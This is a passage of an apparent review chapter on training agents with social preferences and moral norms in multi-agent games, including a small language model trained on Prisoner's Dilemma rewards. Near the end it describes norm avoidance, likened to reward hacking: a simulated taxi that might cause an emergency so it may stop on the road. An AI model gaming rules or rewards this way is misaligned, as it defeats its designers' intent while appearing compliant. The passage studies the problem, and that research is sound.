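The easiest way to reduce inequality is often to make somebody worse off. Hughes and colleagues showed this with two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. The poorer agent gained nothing by pressing it, but envious agents did so anyway. The group's equality score would be higher afterwards, although the group had fewer apples.

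Guilt can have a similar effect, leading agents to level themselves down. In the example with $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, if $\beta$ is above 0.05, the guilt from eating an apple outweighs its reward for an agent that stays ahead of everyone, so the agent does best to stop eating. In Mohamed and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, agents that saw true payoffs and had a strong aversion to being ahead harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. The researchers had to use a weak penalty, which also limited its possible benefit.

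Results were worse in Commons Harvest, where inequity-averse agents with true payoffs had an average collective return of −1,935. Apples cannot produce a negative total, so the loss came from fines, and it equals about 38 hits per episode before counting any apples picked. The return varied widely between runs (±4,576), so a few very bad runs may account for most of the loss. Agents with estimated payoffs, a look-ahead and a weaker aversion to being behind avoided this loss, but they earned only 271, compared with 211 for selfish agents.

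This is hard to reconcile with Hughes and colleagues' finding that envy improves cooperation in Harvest. The two studies used different learning algorithms, maps and group sizes, and either result could be typical. Even in the earlier study, though, the agents lost a lot of reward to fines, so the difference may be partly one of degree. An envious agent can protect the apples by fining others well, but if it fines too readily, it starts a fight in which all the agents fine each other, and no term in its reward would make it stop.

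Benevolence did better in output. With true payoffs, benevolent agents earned 657 in total in Commons Harvest, but one agent took about 560 of this and Nash welfare was only 6. With estimates in the policy update, they earned 416, about twice as much as selfish agents, and Nash welfare rose to 36. However, fairness scores in this game need careful interpretation, because agents can share equally without any concern for one another if they all harvest at about the same rate. Mohamed and colleagues included a control agent whose reward was only a rescaled version of its own payoff, with no information about the others, and it had the highest Nash welfare, 42.

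### Sensitivity to weights, numbers and vision

All of these researchers had to choose weights, and the best choice changed with the game. McKee and colleagues tuned the weight on the distance from the target angle to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Clean Up. Wei and colleagues used $\rho = 0.2$ in Clean Up and 0.6 in Harvest. Mohamed and colleagues retuned their weights for each game and group size. In Escape Room, 7 of the 16 versions they tried with estimated payoffs came close to the best result with two agents, but only 2 or 3 did with five or more agents.

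The effect of a social preference also depends on group size. An inequity-averse agent in a larger group has more co-players to fall behind. In Clean Up, inequity-averse groups that used true payoffs picked 820 apples with three agents, 964 with five and 345 with seven. Groups that used estimated payoffs and a look-ahead still picked about 1,000 with seven. In Commons Harvest with nine agents, nearly every type of agent with a social preference ended up fighting, including the benevolent ones.

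Mohamed and colleagues repeated Clean Up with each agent seeing only a 15 × 15 window around itself, as in the experiments of Hughes and colleagues. The look-ahead, which had made inequity aversion work when agents could see the whole map, now made it fail, and the inequity-averse agents with estimates and a look-ahead earned nothing. Agents with a memory of earlier observations recovered only to about 400 apples.

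The payoff estimates did not cause the drop in harvest, as their correlation with the true rewards was still 0.98 to 0.99. Removing the look-ahead brought the agents back to 111 apples, and adding it to agents that saw true payoffs cut their harvest from 573 apples to none. The critic had to predict another agent's future payoffs from a small window onto a different part of the map. Its predictions were often wrong, so agents reacted to payoff gaps that did not exist.

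Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update performed much better. With the small window, they picked about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, roughly as many as with the full map, and 1,725 when they also had a memory. Estimation errors make the learning signal noisier for these agents, but they do not create a false lead that the agents then try to eliminate.

Preferences that compare agents' payoffs therefore share the work well but are fragile, while preferences that add up payoffs are more robust but may leave one agent doing the work for no return. Changing where the estimates enter reduces this trade-off a little, since including benevolence in the policy update raised the poorest agent's return in Clean Up from 0 to 83.

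### Whose turn is it?

Escape Room shows a different limit. In every successful group, two agents always went to the door and the other three always took the penalty for pulling the lever. Somebody has to pull it in every episode, so the roles can only be fair if the agents take turns.

Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger, a running average of what every agent had earned over about the last hundred episodes. If an agent has been ahead, the ledger reduces its reward from new gains. With five inequity-averse agents, this spread the burden on all eight seeds. The worst-off agent went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining about 1.3. But the group earned only 13.1 points of a possible 17.

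The missing quarter came from poor coordination. At the first step, each agent pulled the lever with a probability of about 0.35. Exactly three agents pulled it 18% of the time, as expected if five agents choose independently at that rate. Otherwise, either too few pulled and the door stayed shut, or too many pulled and the extra pulls were wasted.

Mohamed and colleagues tried two ways of giving benevolent agents with the same kind of ledger better information about payoffs. They replaced the private ledgers with one accurate ledger shared by all, and they let each agent see how far ahead it had been when it chose its action. Neither change recovered more than a small part of the loss. The agents knew who had been giving up payoff, but they had no way to agree on who should do so this time. A rule for taking turns, or a shared signal such as a coin toss, could settle that, but a reward computed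 only from payoffs includes neither.

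## Direct comparisons of outcome rewards and written norms

The simulations described so far tested rewards that depend on payoffs, and each research group used its own games and learning algorithm. Comparing these rewards with norm-based ones requires giving both kinds to the same learner in the same game, as Tennant and colleagues did in their 2023 experiments with pairs of agents. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt with the payoffs given earlier, and added the Volunteer's Dilemma. In that game, each agent earns 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 2. An agent does best to defect unless it expects its partner to defect too.

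All the agents used Q-learning. Each agent estimated how much reward would follow from cooperating and from defecting, given what both agents did in the previous round. It chose the action with the higher estimate, except when it moved at random, and corrected the estimate after each round. Every move was random at the start, and the share of random moves fell steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds. Each pair of agents played 100 separate runs of each game.

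The agents differed only in their rewards. A selfish agent received its payoff from the game. The others received a moral reward instead, so the points they earned affected their learning only if the moral reward depended on points.

Two of the moral rewards are outcome-based. The utilitarian agent receives the sum of both payoffs, which in a two-player game amounts to a linear SVO of 45°. The equality agent receives 1 minus the ratio of the payoff gap to the payoff sum. It gets 1 when both agents earn the same, whatever the amount, and 0.4 when one earns 4 and the other 1.

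Two other rewards are based on norm compliance. The deontological agent, named after duty-based ethics, loses 5 points when it defects on a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives 0. The kindness agent receives 5 points whenever it cooperates, whoever the partner is. A mixed agent receives the average of the equality reward and a bonus of 1 for cooperating.

Tennant and colleagues judged each pair by its total payoff, the equality measure, and the payoff of the agent that earned less. The table gives all three for a single round of each game.

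| Total / equality / minimum | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 / 1 / 3 | 8 / 1 / 4 | 10 / 1 / 5 |
| One defects | 5 / 0.4 / 1 | 7 / 0.57 / 2 | 5 / 0.4 / 1 |
| Both defect | 4 / 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 / 2 |

### Who cooperated with whom

The next table gives the share of runs that ended each way. "The four" are the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents, which behaved almost identically.

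| Pair and result | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the four: both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two equality agents: both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| Two selfish agents: both defect | 100% | at most 25% | 36% |
| Selfish agent exploits one of the four | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
| Equality agent exploits one of the four | 15–20% | 56–57% | 13% |

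In every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the four cooperated with each other and let the selfish agent exploit them. An exploited agent and its selfish partner together earned 5 per round, which is more than two defectors earn, but the exploited agent earned only 1. The equality agent defected whenever its partner was selfish, so each earned 2.

The equality agent did much worse than the four when paired with another equality agent. It earns the full reward for equal payoffs whether both agents cooperate or both defect, so chance decides which outcome a pair settles on, and close to half of the runs ended in mutual defection. Mutual defection lowered payoffs most in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where it gives each agent 3 points a round less than mutual cooperation. The equality agent even produced less equality than the four did, because it sometimes exploited them. In longer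 training runs it slowly learned to cooperate fully, so its poor results are partly due to unfinished learning.

The selfish agent had not finished learning either. Against a partner that always cooperates, it earns most by defecting in the Volunteer's Dilemma and by cooperating in the Stag Hunt. But it ended up cooperating with the four agents in over 40% of Volunteer's Dilemma runs and defecting against them in up to 43% of Stag Hunt runs. More rounds could therefore change the percentages for those two games.

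The deontological agent's norm allows it to defect on a partner that has just defected, but it cooperated anyway. This was probably due to the way the program breaks ties, since both choices earn 0 in that situation and their Q-learning estimates, which started at zero, stayed there. A small change in the code might have produced an agent that defended itself, with the same norm and the same penalty.

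One outcome-based agent, the utilitarian, behaved like the two norm-based agents, while the other outcome-based agent did not. Behavior in these games depended on whether the reward made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the partner did. A sum of payoffs and a bonus for cooperating both do that here, but a measure of equality does not. The mixed agent fits this account. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gets a higher reward for cooperating with a defector than for defecting, as long as equality makes up less than 62.5% of its reward. Tennant and colleagues found that only a very high weight on equality made it more defensive and less cooperative.

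These experiments were also an easy test of the norms, because the moral reward replaced the payoff and an agent with a norm therefore lost nothing it valued when a partner exploited it. The results don't show how large a penalty has to be when a designer adds it to an environment's own reward.

### When agents choose their partners

Agents outside a laboratory game can often avoid partners that exploit them. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, let agents choose their partners. Each population had 16 agents. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw every other agent's last move, chose one of them and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 3, and mutual defection gave each 1. If only one defected, it received 4 and its partner received 0.

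Each population mixed selfish agents, the four pure moral types from the earlier experiments and four antisocial types with the reverse rewards. One antisocial type's reward rose as the pair's total earnings fell, and another type received a bonus for every defection. Each population had eight agents of one type and one agent of each of the other eight types. The researchers ran each population 20 times.

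With a utilitarian or kindness majority, about 70% of agents were cooperating by the end, compared with about 60% with a deontological majority and fewer still with an equality majority. The deontological agents learned to cooperate almost all the time, and did so earlier than the utilitarian agents. Overall cooperation was still lower with a deontological majority than with a utilitarian one because deontological agents tended to choose the most aggressive agents as partners, and these repeatedly defected against them.

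This follows from the wording of the norm. An agent in this simulation moves at random 5% of the time, so a deontological agent defects by accident in about 2.5% of its rounds. It loses 5 points for each accident if its partner cooperated last time, or 0.125 points a round on average, and nothing if its partner defected. The difference is tiny, but nothing else in the agent's reward offsets it, because the agent loses no points when it is exploited. Avoiding cooperators was therefore the safest way to obey the norm.

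The other rewards do not create this incentive. A utilitarian agent that cooperates earns 6 with a cooperator and 4 with a defector, so it has a reason to choose cooperators even without a rule about partner choice. The kindness agent earns 5 with either, so it has no reason to prefer one.

Deontological agents had the lowest game payoffs of any type, yet they earned high moral rewards in many populations, especially among other deontological agents. A designer who tracked only norm compliance would have missed the problem. Antisocial agents benefited especially from this population. Tennant and colleagues conclude that a narrowly defined norm can lead agents to sabotage themselves and harm the group. Adding the agent's own payoff to the reward would probably have removed this incentive, because a cooperative partner is worth 3 points a round and the risk of an accident takes away only 0.125.

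The equality majority was better at getting a selfish agent to cooperate. A selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time among equality agents, but among utilitarian agents its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Agents that cooperate with everyone give a selfish agent little reason to cooperate, apart from the chance that others will choose it more often. Even so, the population with the most equality fell well short of equal payoffs, and its equality came from mutual defection as often as from mutual cooperation.

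### The same rewards in a language model

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the two kinds of reward to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model with about 2 billion parameters. The prompt described a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs of the partner-choice study and gave both players' moves from the last round. The model had to answer "action1" or "action2", and lost 6 points for any other answer. The prompt never mentioned cooperation or the name of the game, to keep the model from repeating what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes of a few rounds each, mostly against a tit-for-tat opponent, which copied the model's previous move. They averaged their results over five runs.

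The model learned to defect when trained on its own payoff and to cooperate when trained on the sum of both players' payoffs. When training included a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, it almost never defected in that situation. It also tended to cooperate in general, which the norm did not require.

A fourth version received both its own payoff and the penalty, which is closer to what a designer would do in practice. Defecting gains this agent 1 point and brings a 3-point penalty only if the partner has just cooperated, so, based on the payoff tables, the agent should copy its partner's last move. The model learned to avoid defecting on cooperators, and otherwise it cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs. So an agent can learn to follow a norm despite a selfish incentive to break it, if the penalty is larger than the gain from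 breaking it, and an agent trained this way need not let others exploit it.

The researchers then tested whether the training carried over to games the model had not seen. They gave it new labels and four other payoff tables, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. One table deliberately made mutual defection pay more than mutual cooperation: two defectors earned 4 each, two cooperators earned 1 each, and a mismatch paid nothing. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the best moral reward available and the reward the model got.

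The model with the norm penalty had very little regret by its own standard in any game. The utilitarian model did well where cooperation raises the total and badly in the perverse game, because it chose the cooperative label almost every time, whatever the payoffs. Against a random opponent in that game, always cooperating produces an average total of 1 point a round, compared with 4 for always defecting. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model, although rewarded for outcomes, learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always best in the game used for training.

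The norm's low regret is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model successfully transferred the rule to the perverse game, where the rule is a bad one. In that game, an agent that never defects on a cooperator helps keep a pair at 1 point each when they could have 4.

Some of the transfer may have come from the labels. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the selfish model appeared highly moral and the moral models appeared worse, because each kept choosing the label it had learned. Reversing the order of the rows and columns in the payoff table had a similar effect. The new labels, "action3" and "action4", came in the same order as the old ones, so a model could have transferred its behaviour by treating the lower number as cooperation. Labels cannot explain all of the transfer, because the model trained on the norm also responded to its opponent's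 previous move. When the researchers replaced the payoffs with a story about cleaning the house with a flatmate, the models' choices became more random, though those trained on moral rewards still leaned towards cooperating.

*MoralReason* (2025) found the opposite ranking in a different kind of test. Language models were trained with utilitarian or deontological rewards on written moral dilemmas, then scored on dilemmas unlike those in training. Scores rose from about 0.21 to 0.96 for the utilitarian model and 0.66 for the deontological one. However, these scores measure agreement with a moral theory, and a written dilemma has no partner who might cooperate with or exploit the model. Neither study settles whether norms or outcomes transfer better, and a model of 2 billion parameters is a weak guide to the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

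### What it takes to write a norm down

The penalty in these experiments needed very little specification, less than most norms need. The designer supplied a forbidden action, the circumstances in which it was forbidden and the number of points the agent lost for taking it, and the agent could observe all three.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes π-NoCCHIO, a system for training agents on explicit norms. It pairs a reinforcement learning agent with advisors that reason about rules. In the main experiments, the agent is a simulated taxi, and the rules include bans on speeding and stopping on the road.

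The designer of such a system must first supply definitions, which philosophers call constitutive norms, that translate raw observations into terms a rule can use. For instance, leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, but not if the person is the manager. The designer must also write the rules, each of which obliges, permits or forbids something, perhaps only in certain conditions, and list the exceptions and any exceptions to those exceptions. In π-NoCCHIO, the exceptions take the form of arguments that attack one another. Different parties, such as the user, the manufacturer or the police, can each contribute arguments, and the advisors work out whether the rule applies in the current situation.

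The verdict then becomes a signal for the learning agent. Alcaraz criticises an earlier system, which he helped to build, for turning the verdict into a number and combining it with the task's reward, because an agent can then gain by breaking a norm if the reward is large enough. The same problem applies to Tennant and colleagues' language model. With a penalty of 3, it would do better to betray a cooperator if the gain from betrayal rose from 1 point to 4. π-NoCCHIO builds on a method that puts compliance ahead of reward and uses the task's reward to choose among the actions that comply best.

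Writing a norm takes work, but anyone can then compare the agent's conduct with the rule. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) point out in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* that this makes it easier for regulators to oversee a system and impose penalties. The agent also has less to observe. In the language model experiments, the utilitarian reward required both players' payoffs in every round, while the norm required only a memory of the partner's last move.

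### Where written norms fail

The deontological agents that sought out defectors were following a rule that was too narrow. It covered how to treat a partner but not how to choose one, and the designers discovered the gap only when they added partner choice to the game. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant and colleagues argue that such gaps are unavoidable, since nobody can list every situation an agent will meet. Their example is the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human being. Programmers have no general definition of harm to use, because harm means different things in different places. A written rule can also leave out things people want but would not think to state.

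Rules can also contradict one another. Asimov wrote about a robot that endangered the people around it by standing still, because moving in either direction made it more likely to break one of its laws. The usual remedy is to rank the rules, and *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much then depends on the ranking. Its benchmark consists of 98 grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which saving some people means harming others. Like the grid games in earlier sections, these worlds unfold over many steps, but they have only one agent, so they test how it handles conflicting norms, not whether a group will cooperate.

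In one of these worlds, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a switch that sends the trolley towards three others, or push one bystander onto the track, which saves the five. The agent has an outcome-based norm to minimise deaths and a conduct-based norm never to harm someone by pushing them. Each norm gives a score between 0 and 1, and the higher-ranked norm has 200 times the weight of the lower. The overall scores below use these weights.

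| | Do nothing (5 die) | Pull the switch (3 die) | Push (1 dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on pushing ranked first | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.004 |
| Fewest deaths ranked first | 0.005 | 0.403 | 0.796 |

Swapping the order of the norms changes the best action from pulling the switch to pushing the bystander. When the ban ranks first, doing nothing scores almost as well as pulling the switch, even though two more people die, so an agent in training would have little incentive to learn which is better. Rosen and colleagues report that standard algorithms for learning under safety constraints had serious limitations on these tasks. People also disagree about the right order, and writing the norms more carefully does not resolve that disagreement.

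An agent can also exploit the exceptions in a rule. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not intend. For example, a taxi that may stop on the road only in an emergency might learn to cause one if stopping there would bring it more reward. It would still comply with the rule, so checking its conduct against the rule would not reveal the problem. Alcaraz doubts that writing better rules is enough, because flaws have slipped past careful designers throughout the history of computing, and he proposes training methods that discourage the behaviour.

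The exceptions are the hardest part to write by hand, so he also developed an algorithm that extracts them from records of behaviour. This leaves the designer with less to specify and is a step towards the agents in the next section that infer norms from what a group does.

### Raising the price of good behaviour

Agents that cooperate for different reasons can be hard to tell apart. The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents behaved alike with nearly every partner in the paired games, and a selfish agent can also cooperate when it benefits from doing so. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose increasing what an agent must give up to behave well and seeing which agents stop. They give the example of a charity volunteer. Someone who volunteers only to impress a date will probably leave when the date does, while someone who cares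 about the charity will stay for longer shifts. Researchers who study animal motivation use a similar method, increasing the work needed for a reward until the animal gives up.

The method depends on two comparisons. An agent with a moral motive should be less sensitive to cost than other agents when the behaviour matters morally, but it should still respond to cost when the behaviour does not. Without the second comparison, a researcher could mistake an agent that does the same thing regardless of cost for one with a moral motive.

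Mao and colleagues tested this in a small simulated orchard. A tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent can reach only the shrubs, grasps fruit on 30% of its attempts, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see which fruit is yellow, so the short agent has to show what it wants by trying to pick it. The tall agent helps if it then picks that fruit and drops it for the short agent to eat. A strip of desert separates the yellow fruit from the red. The wider the desert, the more time the tall agent spends walking when it could be eating.

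The tall agents had a guilt level $\beta$ of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They trained with deserts up to 15 squares wide and were then tested on new widths up to 20. As the desert widened, the agent with the strongest guilt consistently helped more than the middle one, and the agent with the weakest guilt stopped helping once there was any desert to cross. Mao and colleagues do not conclude that the agent with the strongest guilt was more moral, because they made only the first comparison. They doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were removed, which would suggest that the agents help out of habit rather than concern.

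How often an agent helps also doesn't fully show how it responds to cost. Like those of Hughes and colleagues, these agents compared running totals of reward. With Mao and colleagues' settings, an agent that stayed ahead could lose up to 10 points for each point it earned, even with the weakest guilt. It could avoid this loss by helping or by eating less. A count of how often agents help cannot distinguish an agent that kept eating alone from one that gave up eating.

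All three tall agents had outcome-based rewards, so the experiment does not compare them with an agent that follows a norm. Even with such an agent, increasing the points lost by helping would not be enough to distinguish the two motives. Suppose an agent loses $c$ points by helping and its partner gains $b$. An agent with a linear SVO of 45° helps as long as $c$ is no more than $b$, and an agent that loses $k$ points for refusing helps as long as $c$ is no more than $k$. Both stop helping once $c$ is large enough, and if $b$ and $k$ are both 3, they stop at the same value of $c$.

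To tell the two agents apart, a researcher would also have to change what the partner gains. If $b$ rises from 3 to 6, the first agent will give up as many as 6 points to help, while the second will still give up no more than 3. If the partner gains nothing, the first agent stops performing the act whenever it would lose points by doing so, while the second will still give up as many as 3. An agent that ranks compliance above reward, as π-NoCCHIO is meant to, would keep performing the act in both cases however many points it lost, provided that the rule still applied. These predictions assume that each agent has learned its best behaviour. The selfish and equality agents in the paired games had not done so after 10,000 rounds.

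## Simulations in which agents infer their group's norms

A care robot that starts work in a new home, or a car that drives in several cities, will encounter norms that its designer didn't know about and so couldn't write down. It has to infer these norms, and can do so from sanctions, which show what the group disapproves of, or from ordinary behaviour, which shows what members do and what they avoid.

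### Learning from sanctions

Agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model learn from sanctions. They receive a bonus for zapping another agent with the beam when their classifier predicts that the group would disapprove of that agent's behavior, and a penalty for zapping it otherwise.

Each classifier learns from the public record of sanctions. Whenever an agent has another within range, the record includes whether it fired and what it saw just beforehand. When an agent next has someone in range, the classifier outputs disapproval if it estimates at least a 50% chance of a sanction.

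The training method makes the classifier sensitive to weak patterns. Agents hold fire far more often than they shoot, so Vinitsky and colleagues average the classifier's errors separately over the two kinds of event and give both averages equal weight. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose agents have 1,000 chances to fire and take 40 of them. They fire at idle grey agents 24 times in 400 chances (6%) and at working, coloured agents 16 times in 600 (about 3%). Grey agents then make up 60% of the targets but only 39% of the agents that others spared. With equal weights, the classifier's estimate for a grey agent is

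$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.39} \approx 61\%,$$

and for a coloured agent it is about 40%. The verdict on grey agents is therefore disapproval, even though the group let them pass 94% of the time. Every agent now earns a bonus for firing at grey agents and pays for firing at coloured ones, so the gap in the next batch of records will be wider. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, in which agents magnify patterns that arose by chance while they were still acting almost at random.

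The bonus rewards only enforcement, so an idle agent that fires at other idle agents earns as large a bonus as a hard-working one. The idle agent will start to work only if others fire at idle agents often enough for the losses to outweigh the time it saves. The design therefore depends on enough members being willing to punish, which the bonus encourages.

### Results with one crop and one kind of waste

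Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents have to work and also agree on which work to do. In their Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share 384 berry sites, and half the agents prefer red berries while half prefer green. The second game, Clean Up with a start-up problem, has two kinds of waste. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and none grow if agents clean both kinds equally, so an agent that cleans the wrong kind cancels somebody else's work. As in the driving game, concern for others' payoffs would not determine the choice, since an all-red field and an all-green one are worth the same to the group.

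In 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, groups with the norm reward earned a higher collective return than otherwise identical agents without it. On average, the most common colour covered more than half the field, well short of a single crop. The growth rates imply that if one colour covers half the field and the other two share the rest equally, berries ripen only about 13% faster than in an even mixture, whereas a single colour triples the rate. Results varied widely between runs. Many groups settled close to a single colour, sometimes blue, which no agent preferred, and one group returned to complete free-riding late in training.

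In ten runs of Clean Up, the agents with the norm reward concentrated on one kind of waste, and their collective return was again higher. These returns include the points agents lost when others zapped them.

The agents achieved this without punishing less. The total number of zaps was about the same with and without the norm reward in Allelopathic Harvest, and it went up with the reward in Clean Up. Agents without the reward also zap often, because freezing a rival helps them reach a berry first. With the reward, idle agents and agents planting the second most common colour became more likely to be hit than agents planting the dominant colour, which gave each agent a reason to plant the dominant one.

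The size of the bonus may explain why the number of zaps rose in only one game. A correct shot earned 0.2 points in Allelopathic Harvest, a fifth of the value of an ordinary berry, but 1 point in Clean Up, as much as an apple. Vinitsky and colleagues also tried Clean Up with a bonus and a penalty of 0.9 each. An agent could then fire against the group's pattern and still gain net reward if doing so got it an extra apple. The collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of agents with no norm reward.

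In one Clean Up experiment, each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions that the agent had observed itself, because a public record of every sanction may not exist outside a simulation. These groups did better than agents without the norm reward but not as well as groups with the public record. Each agent had fewer examples to learn from, and different agents saw different ones.

These comparisons are all with agents that have no social motive. They show that rewarding enforcement can start and sustain cooperation in a group that starts without norms. They don't show that it works better than inequity aversion or concern for others' payoffs, because Vinitsky and colleagues did not train agents with those rewards in the same games.

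### Learning from what others do

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built agents that can learn norms without sanctions. If an agent passes up an apple it could have eaten, a rule against taking that apple would explain why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, describes norms more generally as collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain.

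The game combines parts of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, and gives each agent its own land and a visible role as cleaner, farmer or egalitarian. The learner starts with 68 candidate rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. A prohibition forbids a kind of action when it has a particular result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to somebody else. An obligation requires an agent to bring about a result by a deadline once a trigger occurs.

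The learner begins with a belief of 5% in each rule. After seeing another agent act, it updates the odds of each rule separately by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(v \mid \text{action})}{P(\text{not } v \mid \text{action})} = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid v)}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{not } v)} \times \frac{P(v)}{P(\text{not } v)}$$

To find the two probabilities of the action, the learner works out how valuable each available action would be to the other agent if the rule were in force and if it were not. It then assumes that the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action, so the agent is more likely to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones.

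Suppose an agent comes to an apple on a neighbour's land and can either take it or walk on. The situation is invented, and so is the simplification that nothing else matters to the agent, but the numbers for the reward, the cost and the starting belief are those of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan. Taking the apple is worth 1 point and walking on is worth 0. If a property rule is in force, breaking it costs 1 point, so taking the apple is worth 0 as well. The probability of walking on is then

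$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^0} = 0.50 \ \text{ with the rule, and } \ \frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^1} \approx 0.27 \ \text{ without it.}$$

Each time the learner sees an agent walk on, it multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. The odds start at 0.05/0.95, about 0.053, and rise to 0.098 after one observation, which is a belief of 9%. The belief is 54% after five observations and 96% after ten.

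When an agent takes the apple, the learner multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.73, or about 0.68. If this happens right after the tenth observation, its belief falls to just under 95%. The learner also becomes convinced faster if it thinks others dislike breaking the rule more. With a penalty of 3 points instead of 1, it reaches 95% after five observations, and a single theft lowers its belief in the rule sharply.

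In these experiments, some agents obeyed a rule once their belief in it reached 95%. Others drew a set of rules at random and replaced it every 10 or 15 steps. The threshold gives steadier behaviour, while random draws lead agents to try out rules they are unsure about.

In either case the agent plans in two modes. Normally it collects apples and counts a penalty for every prohibition it would break. When an obligation is triggered, it switches to fulfilling that obligation by the most efficient route, still counting those penalties, and then goes back to collecting apples. If several obligations are triggered, it deals with them in order.

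### What the rule learners got right and wrong

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules with complete certainty. The rules included bans on taking a neighbour's apples and overharvesting, and obligations to clean the river and pay the cleaner. The learner learned most of them within a single episode of 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents in earlier work needed to learn norms by trial and error. Vinitsky and colleagues' groups, for instance, did most of their learning during the first 100 million steps.

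The contrast exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The rule learner started with a working model of its environment, a short list of possible rules and three agents that already followed them. The agents that learned from sanctions started with random movements in a group that had no existing norm. The rule learner also does much more computation per step. The comparison shows how far a learner can get with little experience when a designer supplies the right candidate rules, but it does not separate the benefit of the method from that of the head start.

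The learner missed one of the five rules, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner, and ended with an average belief of only 40% in it. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The learner treated these failed attempts as evidence against the rule, while a person who saw somebody chase the cleaner with an apple would probably infer that the rule existed.

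It believed in false rules far more often than it missed real ones. By the end, it had learned 83% of the rules in force, but only 32% of the rules it believed in, about four out of thirteen, were in force. Early in the episode, 47% of its believed rules had been right, so with more observation it picked up false rules along with true ones.

Some of the false rules described side effects. The cleaner never let the river become more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when the river was dirtier than that, and it concluded that moving then was forbidden. Other false rules were weaker or stronger versions of true ones. The learner judges each rule as if it were the only one, so it can't recognise when another rule already explains what it sees. An agent that leaves the last apple on a neighbour's tree might be respecting property or protecting the tree, and the learner counts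 this as evidence for both rules.

In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, the collective return kept growing and few fields dried out when the experienced agents followed the five rules. Without the rules, the fields dried out quickly. Three of the four agents had these rules from the start, so this result mainly reflects the value of the rules themselves. The cleaning obligations contributed most, while the limits on picking from sparse patches had little effect, possibly because the apples they saved were offset by apples that nobody ate.

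Three learners with no experienced agents to copy could also agree on a set of rules by trying some out and watching each other, although many of these rules were useless. None of these agents needed sanctions, because the designer had given each one a built-in penalty for breaking any rule it believed existed. The method would not restrain an agent without this penalty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions for such cases, since a sanction is both evidence that a rule exists and a reason to obey it.

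### Learning whom the group listens to

Many groups let an authority, such as a chief, a court or a committee, set their norms. A newcomer can then learn whom to listen to instead of learning each rule. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Normative Modules* with agents built on the language model GPT-4.

In their simulated village, members can harvest several kinds of fruit, and the newcomer's instructions state that the community does better if everyone harvests the same one. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. Villagers can criticise each other in words. The newcomer's only goal is to be a good citizen.

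Before choosing a fruit, the newcomer with a normative module asks the language model whether the community would criticise each option and whether each chieftain would. The newcomer gives each chieftain a weight and updates the weights with the weighted majority algorithm, which reduces the weight of any chieftain whose prediction turns out wrong. Suppose two chieftains start with a weight of 1 and each error halves a chieftain's weight. If one is wrong three times and the other is always right, their weights become 1/8 and 1, and the newcomer will almost ignore the first.

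In the first experiment, the only chieftain had no real authority. The other villagers harvested something else and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one other villager, the newcomer with the module often obeyed the chieftain. With five, it almost never did, while a newcomer without the module kept obeying much of the time. In the second experiment there were several chieftains, and all the villagers followed the same one. The newcomer with the module harvested that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every version. A newcomer without the module often failed to settle on that fruit, especially when there were few villagers to criticise it.

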